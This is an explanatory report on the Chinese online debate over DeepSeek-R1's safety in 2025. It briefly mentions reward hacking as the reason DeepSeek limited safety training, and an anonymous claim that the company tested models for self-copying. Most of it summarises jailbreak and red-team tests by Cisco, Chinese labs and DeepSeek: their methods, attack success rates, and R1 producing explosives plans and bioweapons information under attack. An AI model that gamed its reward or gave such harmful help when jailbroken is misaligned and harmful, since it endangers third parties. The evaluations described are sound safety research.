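# The Chinese online debate over DeepSeek-R1's safety, January to March 2025

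## DeepSeek-R1 and the mood of the Chinese internet in late January 2025

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, which means it writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. This helps most with mathematics and programming. In its release note, DeepSeek (2025) rated R1 on a par with o1, a reasoning model from the US company OpenAI. DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT License, which lets anyone use, alter and sell it. Within about a week, its app topped Apple's chart of free apps in both China and the United States, and US technology shares fell sharply.

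Criticism from abroad followed almost at once. The US company Cisco reported that R1 had answered all 50 harmful requests in its test. Data protection authorities asked what happened to users' data. Some governments restricted the app on national security grounds, and Dario Amodei, head of the US AI company Anthropic, argued that DeepSeek's success was a reason to tighten chip export controls. Chinese engineers, bloggers, officials and state media responded to all these issues, often without separating them. Participants could easily end up discussing different things, partly because "DeepSeek" could mean either the model file or the online service, and partly because Chinese uses the same word for safety and security.

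### The model and the app

DeepSeek published R1's weights, the numbers a model learns during training. Anyone who downloads them can run R1 on their own machines without DeepSeek seeing the conversation. They can also train it further to remove any refusals it has. The full model has 671 billion parameters and needs powerful server hardware, but DeepSeek also released six much smaller models trained on R1's output.

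Unlike the downloadable model, the DeepSeek app runs on the company's servers, stores user data in China and has added filters. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang et al., 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's own researchers, describes these filters in a version that uses test scores from April 2025, so people arguing in January could not have read it. The system first checks each user message against a list of keywords. If one matches, it sends the exchange to another DeepSeek model, V3, with eleven content standards, and uses V3's output to decide whether to withdraw the answer. The standards cover topics such as weapons instructions, hate speech and invented medical advice, and one requires compliance with local policies, laws and regulations.

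The filters' effect depends on how hard someone tries to get around them. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it is meant to refuse, for instance by framing the request as role-play. Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it misbehave, with jailbreaks or otherwise. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which a jailbreak got an answer.

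For their test, Guo and colleagues wrote 20 Chinese questions for each of 28 kinds of harm, translated them into English, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge the answers. They then randomly combined the questions with prompts from a collection of 2,232 jailbreak templates.

| | Unsafe answers, plain questions | Unsafe answers, with jailbreak | Refusals, with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
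| R1 with the filters | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |

DeepSeek produced these numbers itself, using its own questions, and had an interest in showing that its filters work. The 85.9% figure is easier to believe because DeepSeek had no such interest in it. The filtered service did better under attack than on plain questions, presumably because jailbreak wording triggers the filters more often. Since only the app has the filters, two people could test "DeepSeek" in the same week, one on the downloaded weights and one in the app, and get opposite results that were both correct. The downloaded model is better for privacy, however, because it runs on the user's own machine, while the app sends data to China.

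### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. *此安全非彼安全* (roughly, "this anquan is not that anquan"), a paper by the Wuhan University computer scientist Xingyu Zhao (2026), is about the trouble this causes. Zhao borrows a rule of thumb from two British and American researchers, Bloomfield and Rushby, that safety is about the system harming its surroundings and security is about the surroundings harming the system. One of Zhao's examples dates from the middle of the R1 debate. On 14 February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the change of mission is almost impossible to see if a translator uses *anquan* in both names.

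A Chinese sentence saying that DeepSeek is not *anquan* can mean at least four things: that the model explains how to make explosives, that hackers can break into the servers, that users' data is at risk, or that DeepSeek threatens some country's national security. Jailbreaks are hard to classify even in English, because they involve both an attacker manipulating the model (security) and possible harm to a third party (safety). Zhao classifies resistance to misuse and adversarial attack as AI security, and would like Chinese engineers to call it *anbao* (安保), a word now associated with guarding people and buildings.

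Zhao grants that Chinese researchers know the two concepts differ. Within a single mature field, context can sometimes resolve the ambiguity, but writers have to rebuild the distinction from context each time, and Zhao thinks that is not good enough where fields meet, as they do in AI. Translators into English have to choose one word, and the translator of CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* judged "security" the better fit for most of the text. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a US think tank, found that the ambiguity also often blurs Chinese discussion of extreme AI risks.

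The official Chinese meaning of AI safety is also wider than what most Western testers have in mind. In December 2024 DeepSeek and other Chinese firms signed an industry pledge on AI *anquan*, which the English version rendered as "AI safety and security". In *How China Sees AI Safety* (China Media Project, 2025), Alex Colville reads the pledge alongside standards that China's internet regulator issued in March 2025. The standards require developers to guard against 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top of the list. Developers red-team their models with a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, which they update every month. Some of the 31 risks would be familiar anywhere, but a model that declines to discuss Taiwanese democracy is also "safe" in this sense. The texts contain some support for two readings. Colville concludes that political security comes first, while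 Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw in the same pledge a surprising consensus between Chinese and foreign developers on the need for safeguards.

### Where people argued

Much of the technical argument took place on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site popular with engineers, researchers and students, where a single question can collect hundreds of long answers. R1 made a lasting impression there. Deep News' *Zhihu Releases 2025 Top Ten Questions* (2025) reports that the technology entry in the site's ten questions of the year, published in December, was how to evaluate R1 and R1-Zero, a sister model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone. The question is worded as one about engineering, with safety as at most one part of it.

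WeChat public accounts resemble newsletters. Individuals, companies, newspapers and government bodies use them to publish articles, which readers share in private chats. Weibo is for short public posts, and its hot-search list shows what is currently drawing attention. Celebrities, state media and ordinary users post there, so it is more useful for gauging mood than for finding careful argument.

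None of the three gives a fair sample of what Chinese people thought. Chinese law holds platforms responsible for what their users post, so the companies use keyword filters and human reviewers, who delete posts, hide them from search or suspend accounts. Gu and Heemsbergen (2023), in *The Ambivalent Governance of Platformed Chinese Feminism Under Censorship*, call Weibo "censorship-rich" and examine how users may evade censors with emojis. People also censor themselves. Some views are also promoted. According to Table.Media's *Social media* (2025), the US analysis firm Graphika observed accounts of Chinese diplomats, embassies and state media promoting, in apparent coordination, the idea that DeepSeek was challenging American dominance in AI.

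Censorship probably distorts the record more for some subjects than for others. Complaints about a model's technical weaknesses are not an obvious target for censors, and plenty of them survived. But if few surviving posts agree with foreign governments that DeepSeek is too close to the Chinese state, nobody can tell from those posts alone whether few people thought so or whether such posts were deleted.

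### "National destiny"

The loudest early response was about China's destiny and its rivalry with the United States, not safety. Feng Ji, producer of the hit video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, wrote on Weibo that DeepSeek might be an achievement on the scale of *guoyun* (国运), the nation's destiny or fortune. Afra's *DeepSeek and Destiny* traces the word to traditional cosmology, which tied the fate of the state to the heavens and to the rise and fall of dynasties. Headline writers were soon asking whether DeepSeek had changed the nation's destiny. Zhou Hongyi, chairman of the security company Qihoo 360, described DeepSeek as a key member of a Chinese team of AI "Avengers" taking on the United States.

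Hu Xijin, former editor-in-chief of the state-backed newspaper *Global Times*, wrote that DeepSeek had shaken "the myth of America's invincibility in high tech". Bloomberg's *Chinese Cheer DeepSeek as Tech Victory in Face of US Curbs* quotes both Hu and an unnamed Weibo user, who said the American ban on selling advanced chips to China had "failed completely". Before the argument about R1's safety had properly begun, people were already treating the model as evidence that US export controls had failed.

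The DeepSeek hashtag topped Weibo's hot-search list with 110 million views, and most comments were proud. Dao Insights' *What do Chinese netizens say about DeepSeek, the “ChatGPT killer” AI?* also reports that some users thought DeepSeek's approach still resembled Silicon Valley's. Others were suspicious of founder Liang Wenfeng's ties to a hedge fund because the timing was so good for Chinese technology shares.

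On 28 January, the eve of Chinese New Year, a fake reply to the *guoyun* talk spread widely under Liang's name. It modestly described DeepSeek's work as adding a few screws to the edifice of Chinese language models, and said the real national destiny lay in stubborn people who build with code. Liang had made no public response. He appeared weeks later on state television, at President Xi Jinping's meeting with business leaders. Afra suggests that the text travelled so far because it lacked the usual combative nationalism and showed the humility people hoped for in a Chinese engineer. That is a guess about motives, but it fits the fact that so many people believed the reply was real. It is less clear how far the excitement reached. One reader living in China commented under Afra's essay that they had seen very little new optimism, and wondered whether the mood extended beyond technology circles.

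### The attacks on DeepSeek's servers

In the same days DeepSeek itself came under attack. On 28 January the company reported large-scale malicious attacks on its online services and temporarily limited new registrations, in the main to people with Chinese mobile numbers. The Chinese security firm XLab gave a detailed account, which appeared in Global Times' *DeepSeek faces surging cyberattacks, US IPs among thousands targeting Chinese AI start-up* (2025). XLab had been watching attempts since 3 January to knock the service offline by flooding it with traffic, and it divided them into three phases:

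- On five days between 3 and 13 January, attackers seem to have sent waves of web requests through proxies, intermediary machines that pass traffic along.
- On 20 January and from 22 to 26 January they mostly used reflection. The attacker sends small requests to uninvolved machines and forges DeepSeek's address as the sender, so that those machines send much larger replies to DeepSeek. XLab considers this relatively easy to fend off.
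- On 27 and 28 January the number of attacks surged and proxied web requests became the main method. They imitate normal users, which makes them hard to filter out.

From three in the morning on 28 January, Beijing time, there was also a burst of brute-force attempts to guess passwords.

Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, said the next day that the attack had come from the United States, according to The Star's *Cyberattack on DeepSeek, including brute-force assault, started in US*. XLab's data support a narrower claim, that all the password guessing came from American addresses. Half of those addresses were exits of virtual private networks, servers that forward traffic for customers who may be anywhere in the world. XLab thought this might have to do with DeepSeek's restrictions on overseas users. The flooding came from addresses in the United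 States, Singapore, the Netherlands, Germany and China.

An IP address identifies only the last machine in a chain, which may be a proxy, a rented server or a hijacked computer. In a reflection attack, the addresses the victim sees belong to bystanders by design. XLab named no culprit and listed possible motives ranging from commercial rivalry to sabotage by state-backed hackers. It did link the attacks to earlier ones on *Black Myth: Wukong* and to China's technological rise. In the first *anquan* story that many Chinese readers saw about DeepSeek, the company was therefore the victim.

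### What the opinion studies counted

Several teams have analysed Chinese posts about DeepSeek in bulk. None of them appears to have measured what people thought about R1's missing refusals.

Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Public attitudes toward DeepSeek on Chinese social media*, collected 86,008 Weibo posts and kept 59,679 after cleaning. According to a summary by the AI vendor OwnYourAI, they trained a language model to sort the posts by sentiment, and it labelled 46.3% positive, 39.6% neutral and 14.0% negative. The model was right on 82% of hand-labelled posts. Errors at that rate could easily account for the gap between positive and neutral, but they could account for the gap between positive and negative only if they were heavily skewed in one direction. The posts fell into nine themes, of which industrial change, self-reliance and rivalry with the United States were prominent.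 Typical worries were data security, stability, dependence on hardware and geopolitical risk. Neither of the two peaks in activity was related to a safety finding. The first, on 27 January, came around the time of the app's rise in the App Store, and the second, on 19 March, came when Weibo built DeepSeek into one of its own features.

Another team gathered 253,280 Weibo entries from 20 January to 1 February and found six clusters of topics. One was information security, with keywords such as privacy, data mining, leaks and cybersecurity, so at least some users were worried about their data from the start. Jailbreaks and refusals are not among the keywords, but the timing alone could explain that, since Cisco published its test on 31 January. The team's chart of daily posts peaks at a little over 4,000, so the total is possible only if most entries are not original posts. The finding that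 ordinary users were enthusiastic while experts stayed measured comes from a computer simulation that the team tuned to the data, not from a direct count of what the two groups wrote.

*中美社交媒体关于DeepSeek的讨论主题识别与对比* (2025) compared Weibo with the US platform X and found differences in how their users discussed subjects including risk and ethics.

The best evidence that Weibo users do get angry about AI is Zhang's (2025) *Affective counterpublics under constraint*, a study of 20,037 posts on AI ethics from August 2023 to January 2025. Institutional accounts mostly talked about compliance, while ordinary users responded with satire, outrage and anxiety. Posts that raised existential fears or questions of justice drew up to 7.3 times as much engagement as posts in line with official policy. The users were arguing about misinformation, plagiarism and authorship, which are very different issues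 from whether a chatbot will explain how to build a bomb.

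## The jailbreak tests and what Chinese researchers found

The best-known evidence that R1 failed to refuse harmful requests is a test that Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published on 31 January 2025. The team drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime and misinformation, and a program searched for a jailbreak for each one. To make the results easier to reproduce, the team set the models' temperature to 0, which makes a model always choose its most likely next word. Software detected refusals, people checked the jailbreaks, and the assessment cost less than $50. Dyos (2025) asked DeepSeek for comment for *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts* and got no immediate reply.

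| Model | Attack success rate | Requests out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, open weights) | 96% | 48 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 86% | 43 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 64% | 32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 36% | 18 |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 26% | 13 |

Cisco published these rates as a chart, and press reports document some of them better than others. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* lists all six models and gives 26% for o1 and a range of 36% to 96% for the rest. Gizmodo's *DeepSeek Gets an ‘F’ in Safety From Researchers* gives 96% for Llama, and Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* gives 36% for Claude. TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* gives 86% for "GPT 1.5 Pro", which is not a real model. That figure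 is almost certainly GPT-4o's, because a reader's comment under Cisco's post gives the same one for ChatGPT. Gemini's 64% is the least certain number because it comes from HackSignal's *DeepSeek AI Model Shows Critical Security Flaws in Cisco Testing*, which gets Claude's rate wrong.

With only 50 requests, small differences between models mean little. The program failed twice against Llama and never against R1. If the two models were equally easy to jailbreak, both failures would be against Llama about one time in four by chance. In the same comparison with GPT-4o, all seven failures would be against GPT-4o less than one time in a hundred, and chance cannot explain the 37 failures against o1-preview at all. So the test is good evidence that R1 was much easier to jailbreak than o1-preview or Claude, but not that it was the worst model in the group. CX Today's *Cisco Researchers Shred DeepSeek,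 Blast Its “Safety and Security”* pointed out on 3 February that R1 had not done considerably worse than Llama and GPT-4o. Gizmodo's headline gave DeepSeek an F, but Llama would hardly have passed by the same standard.

Cisco's statement that R1 "failed to block a single harmful prompt" is also easy to misread. The 100% is the share of harmful requests for which Cisco's program found some jailbreak. Cisco gave no figures for requests made without a jailbreak, so the result does not show that R1 answers any harmful question someone types in.

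### The objections to Cisco's test

In the comments under Cisco's post, several readers suspected a sales pitch. Cisco sells a product called AI Defense, which uses a similar testing method, and the post recommends that companies use third-party guardrails. Cisco's commercial interest is a good reason to look for confirmation elsewhere, and DeepSeek itself published some. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* paper reports that, under jailbreaks, the unfiltered model gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time, compared with 36.4% for DeepSeek's own V3, 30.4% for GPT-4o, 29.7% for Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5, 26.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 12.1% for o1. The other companies' figures include the effect of any filters those companies run, which lowers their rates, but V3 had no filter either. In a separate January study, *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025) got ten times as many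 unsafe responses from R1 as from OpenAI's o3-mini. R1 also looked less safe than GPT-4 and GPT-4o in their comparison, though possibly safer than the older GPT-3.5.

One reader told another, "You're confusing the model with the service," and the press confused them too. Dyos reported that the company's chatbot had "big holes in its security safeguards", but Cisco did not describe how it ran R1 or whether any filter was active. DeepSeek's filters stopped most jailbreaks in its own test, so Cisco's 100% figure is not a good description of the app, though it reasonably describes what people get when they download the weights and add no filters.

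A few readers thought that fewer refusals made a better tool, and that a model running on one's own hardware was more secure than o1. The second claim is reasonable if security means privacy, but it does not address Cisco's concern about a model helping its user harm somebody else.

### How Chinese security firms and researchers took it up

Searches found no dated Zhihu answer or WeChat article about Cisco's test, so it is unknown how users of those sites reacted. QiAnXin (2025), a Chinese security company, did repeat the criticism, telling readers of its February magazine that DeepSeek's low-cost training had come at the expense of safety and security and had left the model highly susceptible to algorithmic jailbreaking. The passage follows Cisco's wording almost clause by clause, so it adds no independent evidence. Because *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", the editors translated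 "safety and security" by pairing *anquanxing* with *baozhangxing*, a word closer to "assurance".

QiAnXin's own data covered the large models that Chinese companies and government departments were rushing to install on their own servers. By its count, 88.9% of these private installations were open to anyone on the internet without a password. Outsiders could use them, perhaps extract data, or even delete the model files. Like Cisco, QiAnXin sells security services, but this is a practical worry unrelated to whether R1 refuses harmful requests.

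Researchers at China Unicom, a state-owned telecoms company, ran their own test. In their February paper, *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) cited Cisco's 100% figure in the abstract and wrote that DeepSeek's models had "significant safety deficiencies". They objected that nearly all the existing research was in English. They used CHiSafetyBench, a Chinese test that follows a government standard for generative AI services and covers discrimination, violations of values, commercial violations, infringement of rights and the requirements of particular services. One part uses multiple-choice questions to test whether a model recognises risky content. The other poses risky questions and records whether the model refuses and whether its answer is harmful.

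R1 got 71.4% of the multiple-choice questions right, against 84.2% for V3 and 91.1% for the best model, an older version of Qwen. It was weakest on discrimination, at 50.2%. On the risky questions, R1 refused 67.6% of the time, more often than V3 (59.8%) but less often than the best Qwen model (77.7%). It again did worst on discrimination, refusing only 32.0% of the time.

The same table gives R1 a harm rate of 0%, far from Cisco's 100%, but the tests differed. These questions were in Chinese and dealt largely with discrimination and values, and the researchers did not add jailbreaks. An answer could also count as neither a refusal nor harmful. The 0% still seems too low, because in one of the paper's own examples R1 offers ways to achieve age discrimination.

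In the "values" category, R1 refused 94.0% of risky questions, the highest rate of any model in the comparison, but had the lowest multiple-choice score, 64.9%. In one example, R1 was asked whether someone who posts "evidence" that a disputed reef belongs to the Philippines is inciting secession. It recited the Chinese government's position instead of choosing an option, which Zhang and colleagues call a safe response. If the scoring treated such replies as wrong, R1's low score partly reflects caution.

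China Unicom researchers followed up in March with *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025). They tested the smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output and built versions with stronger safeguards. They then used mathematics, science and programming tests to check whether the changes had damaged the models' reasoning.

### The gap between Chinese and English

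The other evaluation, *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (Ying, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), came in March from Beihang University, the security lab of 360 and two other institutions. The team wrote 3,100 test cases in Chinese and English, based on the same government standard. Language models judged the answers, and people checked samples. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers to plain questions, with the simple average of the four categories in the bottom row. The team left out a fifth category, on specialised services, because judging those answers takes expert knowledge.

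| | R1, Chinese | R1, English | V3, Chinese | V3, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 14.8 | 59.5 | 4.5 | 9.9 |
| Discrimination | 27.3 | 54.3 | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Commercial violations | 28.0 | 69.0 | 12.4 | 11.2 |
| Infringement of rights | 19.7 | 66.1 | 6.1 | 9.4 |
| Average | 22.5 | 62.2 | 9.3 | 12.9 |

Ying and colleagues report an average gap of 21.7 points between the languages, but nearly all of it comes from R1. V3 was less than 4 points worse in English, while R1 was almost 40 points worse. A Chinese user and an American tester could therefore have asked R1 the same questions and formed very different impressions. The gap on "core socialist values" is especially large, which suggests much of R1's political caution did not carry over into English.

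The team then added jailbreaks, and people reviewed all of R1's and V3's answers. The gap between Chinese and English mostly disappeared. R1 typically gave unsafe answers 80–90% of the time in Chinese and 85–95% in English, which is close to DeepSeek's own figure of 85.9%. V3 did worse, reaching 95–100% in many categories.

Other Chinese models did much better. Under jailbreaks, Tencent's Hunyuan gave unsafe answers 1.9% of the time on average, and V3's rate was 66.8 percentage points higher than the average for the other non-reasoning Chinese models. Filters may explain some of the gap, since Hunyuan was slightly safer under attack than on plain questions, as was DeepSeek's filtered service in the company's own test. Even so, the comparison shows that R1's results were not typical of Chinese models.

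These papers are hard to reconcile with the view that criticism of R1's safety was only foreign hostility. A state-owned company cited Cisco's result, accepted it and reported further weaknesses. 360's lab helped to write a paper that ranked DeepSeek's models near the bottom of the Chinese models tested, although 360's chairman had just included DeepSeek in a Chinese team of "Avengers". 360 sells security products, so it can be suspected of commercial motives, as Cisco was, but not of hostility to China. Some foreign critics may still have been unfair, and people can still disagree about what a safe model should refuse, since both Chinese tests count political offences that HarmBench does not.

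### Did cheap training cause the weakness?

Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cost-efficient training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms", naming reinforcement learning, self-evaluation through chains of thought, and distillation (training a small model on a larger one's output). Cisco's test was weak evidence for this, because it compared finished models from different companies and could not isolate the effect of any training method.

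A comparison of R1 with V3 comes closer, since DeepSeek built both on the same base model. The evidence there is mixed:

- On plain questions, Ying and colleagues found R1 worse by 13 points in Chinese and 49 in English. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) also found some evidence that R1 was substantially less safe than V3.
- Zhang and colleagues found that R1 refused risky Chinese questions more often than V3.
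- Under jailbreaks, DeepSeek found R1 far worse than V3, while Ying and colleagues found it somewhat better.

The two jailbreak results may differ because the teams used different attacks. Turning the base model, V3, into a reasoning model probably weakened its refusals of plain requests, at least in English. Low cost probably doesn't explain that change, because V3 was also cheap to train, though Ying and colleagues speculate that V3's low-cost training neglected safety. But o1-preview, another reasoning model, held up best in Cisco's test.

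R1's visible chain of thought may be part of the problem. Ying and colleagues blame it, and they find a similar weakness in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. DeepSeek's own HarmBench results support them. Unfiltered R1 scored 35.0% for safety when the judge saw everything it wrote and 58.0% when the chain of thought was hidden. Even the higher score was below V3's 67.0% and o1's 84.0%. DeepSeek attributes the low score to copyright, because R1 would write out song lyrics on request. That probably doesn't explain Cisco's result, since copyright is not among the kinds of harm Dyos lists from that test.

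*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* gives a simpler explanation, that R1 had not gone through extensive safety training. The revised R1 paper shows that it had some. DeepSeek used 106,000 prompts, with answers labelled safe or unsafe, to train a safety reward model, which scores answers so that training can favour the safe ones. But it used such preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final stage of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek explained that more steps with these rewards might lead to reward hacking, where a model learns to exploit flaws in the scoring instead of improving. If that was the main constraint, the shortage of safety training was at least partly a technical choice rather than a matter of money.

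### DeepSeek's promises and its own tests

DeepSeek signed the AI Safety Commitments, the industry pledge on *anquan*, less than four weeks before it released R1. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), the 17 signatories promised to fund dedicated safety teams, red-team their models, protect data and allow more outside oversight. The promises were voluntary, but a government think tank asked signatories to report by 15 March on how they were carrying them out, including details of their safety teams and test data.

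*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares the Chinese text with the commitments that mostly Western companies had made in Seoul the previous May. Only the Chinese text has a specific line on safeguards for open-source projects. The Seoul text concentrates on setting limits for severe risks and deciding in advance what to do if a model crosses them. Singer also notes that an earlier DeepSeek model had been easy to jailbreak and had reportedly given a user a recipe for methamphetamine. Singer's article appeared three days before Cisco published, so the weakness should not have surprised anyone at DeepSeek.

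DeepSeek published a detailed safety report on R1 only with the revised paper. In it, DeepSeek acknowledges that a jailbroken R1 can produce plans for making explosives, and that better reasoning makes such plans more workable. The company advises anyone who offers R1 as a service to add filters like its own.

DeepSeek rates the unfiltered model's safety as moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's, which is more favorable than its data support. The two models were comparable on plain questions, where 25.2% of R1's answers and 22.0% of GPT-4o's were unsafe, but not under jailbreaks. DeepSeek also tested 50 languages and found no obvious weakness in any of them, whereas Ying and colleagues measured a large gap between Chinese and English. The two teams used different questions and scoring, so both findings could be right.

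DeepSeek may also have tested for more extreme risks. *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* (Chow, 2025) cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that the company had examined whether its models could copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks. DeepSeek did not publish the results, and the source did not make clear which models the company had tested or when. This single anonymous account is weak evidence that the tests happened, and it doesn't show how the models performed.

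### Where safeguards stood in 2026

By May 2026 DeepSeek's models had become much better at refusing plain requests, but not at resisting jailbreaks. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro for the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. The model refused every direct request for help with cyberattacks, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. With jailbreaks, 98–100% of attempts succeeded in every area. The testers used DeepSeek's official developer interface, so any filtering the company applied there did not stop them. One jailbreak already public for an earlier DeepSeek model still worked unchanged.

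Closed models were also vulnerable, though the best were far harder to break. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 of them for Cisco that same month. Single-message attacks succeeded 2.2% to 64.9% of the time, depending on the model. When attackers could continue the conversation and adapt, the range was 7.9% to 88.3%. Success rates rose from 2.2% to 11.2% for Claude Opus 4.5, from 2.7% to 24.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and from 18.1% to 73.4% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the highest rate in Cisco's earlier test of eight open-weight models was 92.8%, for a model from the French company Mistral.

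Cisco's later work is also relevant to two complaints about its R1 test. Conley and Chang state that they tested models without the filters and instructions of a finished product, the distinction readers had wanted in 2025. They also found that turning on reasoning in one of xAI's Grok models lowered the success rate of extended attacks by 45 points, so reasoning evidently does not necessarily make a model easier to jailbreak.

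## Dario Amodei's criticism and the Chinese replies

On 29 January 2025, two days before Cisco published its jailbreak test, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's progress made US export controls on chips more important. The essay is about which countries will have the most powerful AI, and it does not discuss jailbreaks or refusals.

### The essay on export controls

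Amodei first argued that DeepSeek's low costs were normal. Companies keep finding cheaper ways to train models, and he guessed that the cost of a given quality falls about fourfold each year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained 9 to 12 months earlier, had cost "a few $10M's". DeepSeek reported about $6 million for V3, R1's base model. Amodei put V3 about a factor of two behind the leading US models, so on the existing trend it should have cost about an eighth as much as those models (a quarter because a year had passed, then half of that because its quality was lower). If Sonnet cost $40 million, for example, an eighth would be $5 million. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Amodei would not give Sonnet's exact cost.

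Amodei praised the engineering in V3 but thought R1 was much less interesting. R1 added a stage of reinforcement learning, and he argued that several companies could make large gains cheaply at that stage because every company was still spending little on it.

The rest of the argument concerned chips. Amodei cited unconfirmed reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion. Some were probably H20s, which Nvidia could still sell to China, and some H800s, which it could sell until October 2023. Any H100s must have been smuggled. But building AI smarter than almost all humans would take millions of chips and would probably happen in 2026 or 2027, and Amodei thought smuggling on that scale would be very hard to hide. If China got the chips anyway, he expected a "bipolar world" in which China might take the lead, partly by directing more of its talent and money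 to military uses. If China did not get them, the US and its allies would have such models to themselves for a while, and might turn that lead into a lasting one because AI can help build better AI.

Amodei wrote that he did not see DeepSeek itself as an adversary. His objection was to the government it answers to.

### The first replies

Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* reports early reactions from WeChat groups of Chinese AI engineers, product managers and investors. Many members thought Amodei "isn't entirely wrong" but had left out important facts and came across as small-minded. One engineer complained that American AI leaders were now picking political sides. Another member wrote, "Blowing out someone else's candle won't make yours shine any brighter." The groups are private and the speakers anonymous, so it is hard to know how typical these comments were.

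The members also argued about distillation, because OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of training on ChatGPT's answers. One cited a Chinese Academy of Sciences study that found high levels of distillation in most leading models, but not in Claude or Gemini. An intellectual property lawyer doubted that learning from another model's answers infringes copyright if nobody copies its weights, code or private training data. None of this contradicted Amodei, who took no position in his essay on whether DeepSeek had trained on ChatGPT's answers.

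One engineer wrote a full rebuttal that was widely shared, though it agrees with Amodei more than its tone suggests. Like Amodei, he saw DeepSeek's success as the predictable next step on a known path, and credited it to excellent engineering rather than a new architecture. He accepted that export controls make it harder for Chinese teams to get chips and may delay some breakthroughs. But he thought the controls could not decide the outcome, because AI develops more like energy or cloud computing than like nuclear weapons. He argued that AI's spread is now irreversible because so many papers, programs and methods are public.

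Amodei could accept most of that. In an interview a week later, he said China would probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years, and called that timescale almost irrelevant. He wanted a lead of about two years at the moment when AI becomes very powerful. The disagreement therefore depends on whether such a short lead would last. If it would, the later spread of AI comes too late to matter much; otherwise, the engineer is right that controls mainly affect timing. Neither gave much evidence. Amodei offered a lasting lead only as a possibility, and the engineer described it without explaining why it was wrong.

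The engineer made a stronger argument about R1-Zero, R1's sister model. He argued that DeepSeek could have reached its level through reinforcement learning, without any of OpenAI's data. Amodei's essay doesn't mention R1-Zero. A commenter under *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also found this omission strange.

GenAI Assembling's *Why is Anthropic's CEO so hostile towards DeepSeek and Chinese AI?* attributes Amodei's essay to Anthropic's commercial position. Anthropic had not yet released a reasoning model, and the article describes Anthropic's developer prices as the highest in the world. It argues that the company would face awkward questions about its next model's cost and whether its training method was better than DeepSeek's. The article therefore interprets the essay as preparation for a launch. It predicted a general model with stronger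 reasoning, and Anthropic released one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February.

That is a plausible account of why Amodei wanted to play down R1, but the article misreports some of what he wrote. It says he used 50,000 smuggled chips to argue that V3 could not have cost $6 million. He accepted the $6 million figure, used the chips to estimate DeepSeek's total spending, and thought the company had smuggled only some of them. The article also accuses him of contradicting himself by saying that export controls work while alleging smuggling. This objection is weaker because most of the chips may have been legal, but it still counts against him if many H100s were smuggled.

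### The bioweapons test

Amodei criticised DeepSeek's safeguards in an interview that Schneider (2025) published on 5 February in *ChinaTalk*, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology. Near the end, Jordan Schneider asked whether he had anything to say to DeepSeek. Amodei called its staff talented engineers and urged them to take concerns about AI autonomy seriously. He then described a national security test that Anthropic runs to see whether models can produce information about bioweapons that people can't find on Google or easily find in textbooks. DeepSeek's model did "the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested", he said, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever against generating this information".

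Amodei immediately added that he did not think current models were "literally dangerous in this way", though they might be later that year or the next. He hoped that DeepSeek's engineers would come to work in the United States, for Anthropic or another company, or, failing that, that they would take the risks seriously.

Amodei called DeepSeek "the worst" because of its missing refusals. He did not say how accurate or useful its answers were. Kowatek's *Anthropic CEO says DeepSeek was 'the worst'*, apparently a repost of a news story, says that DeepSeek "generated rare information about bioweapons", which is a little more than Amodei claimed. Amodei also didn't say which model he meant, how many questions Anthropic had asked, or whether it had used jailbreaks.

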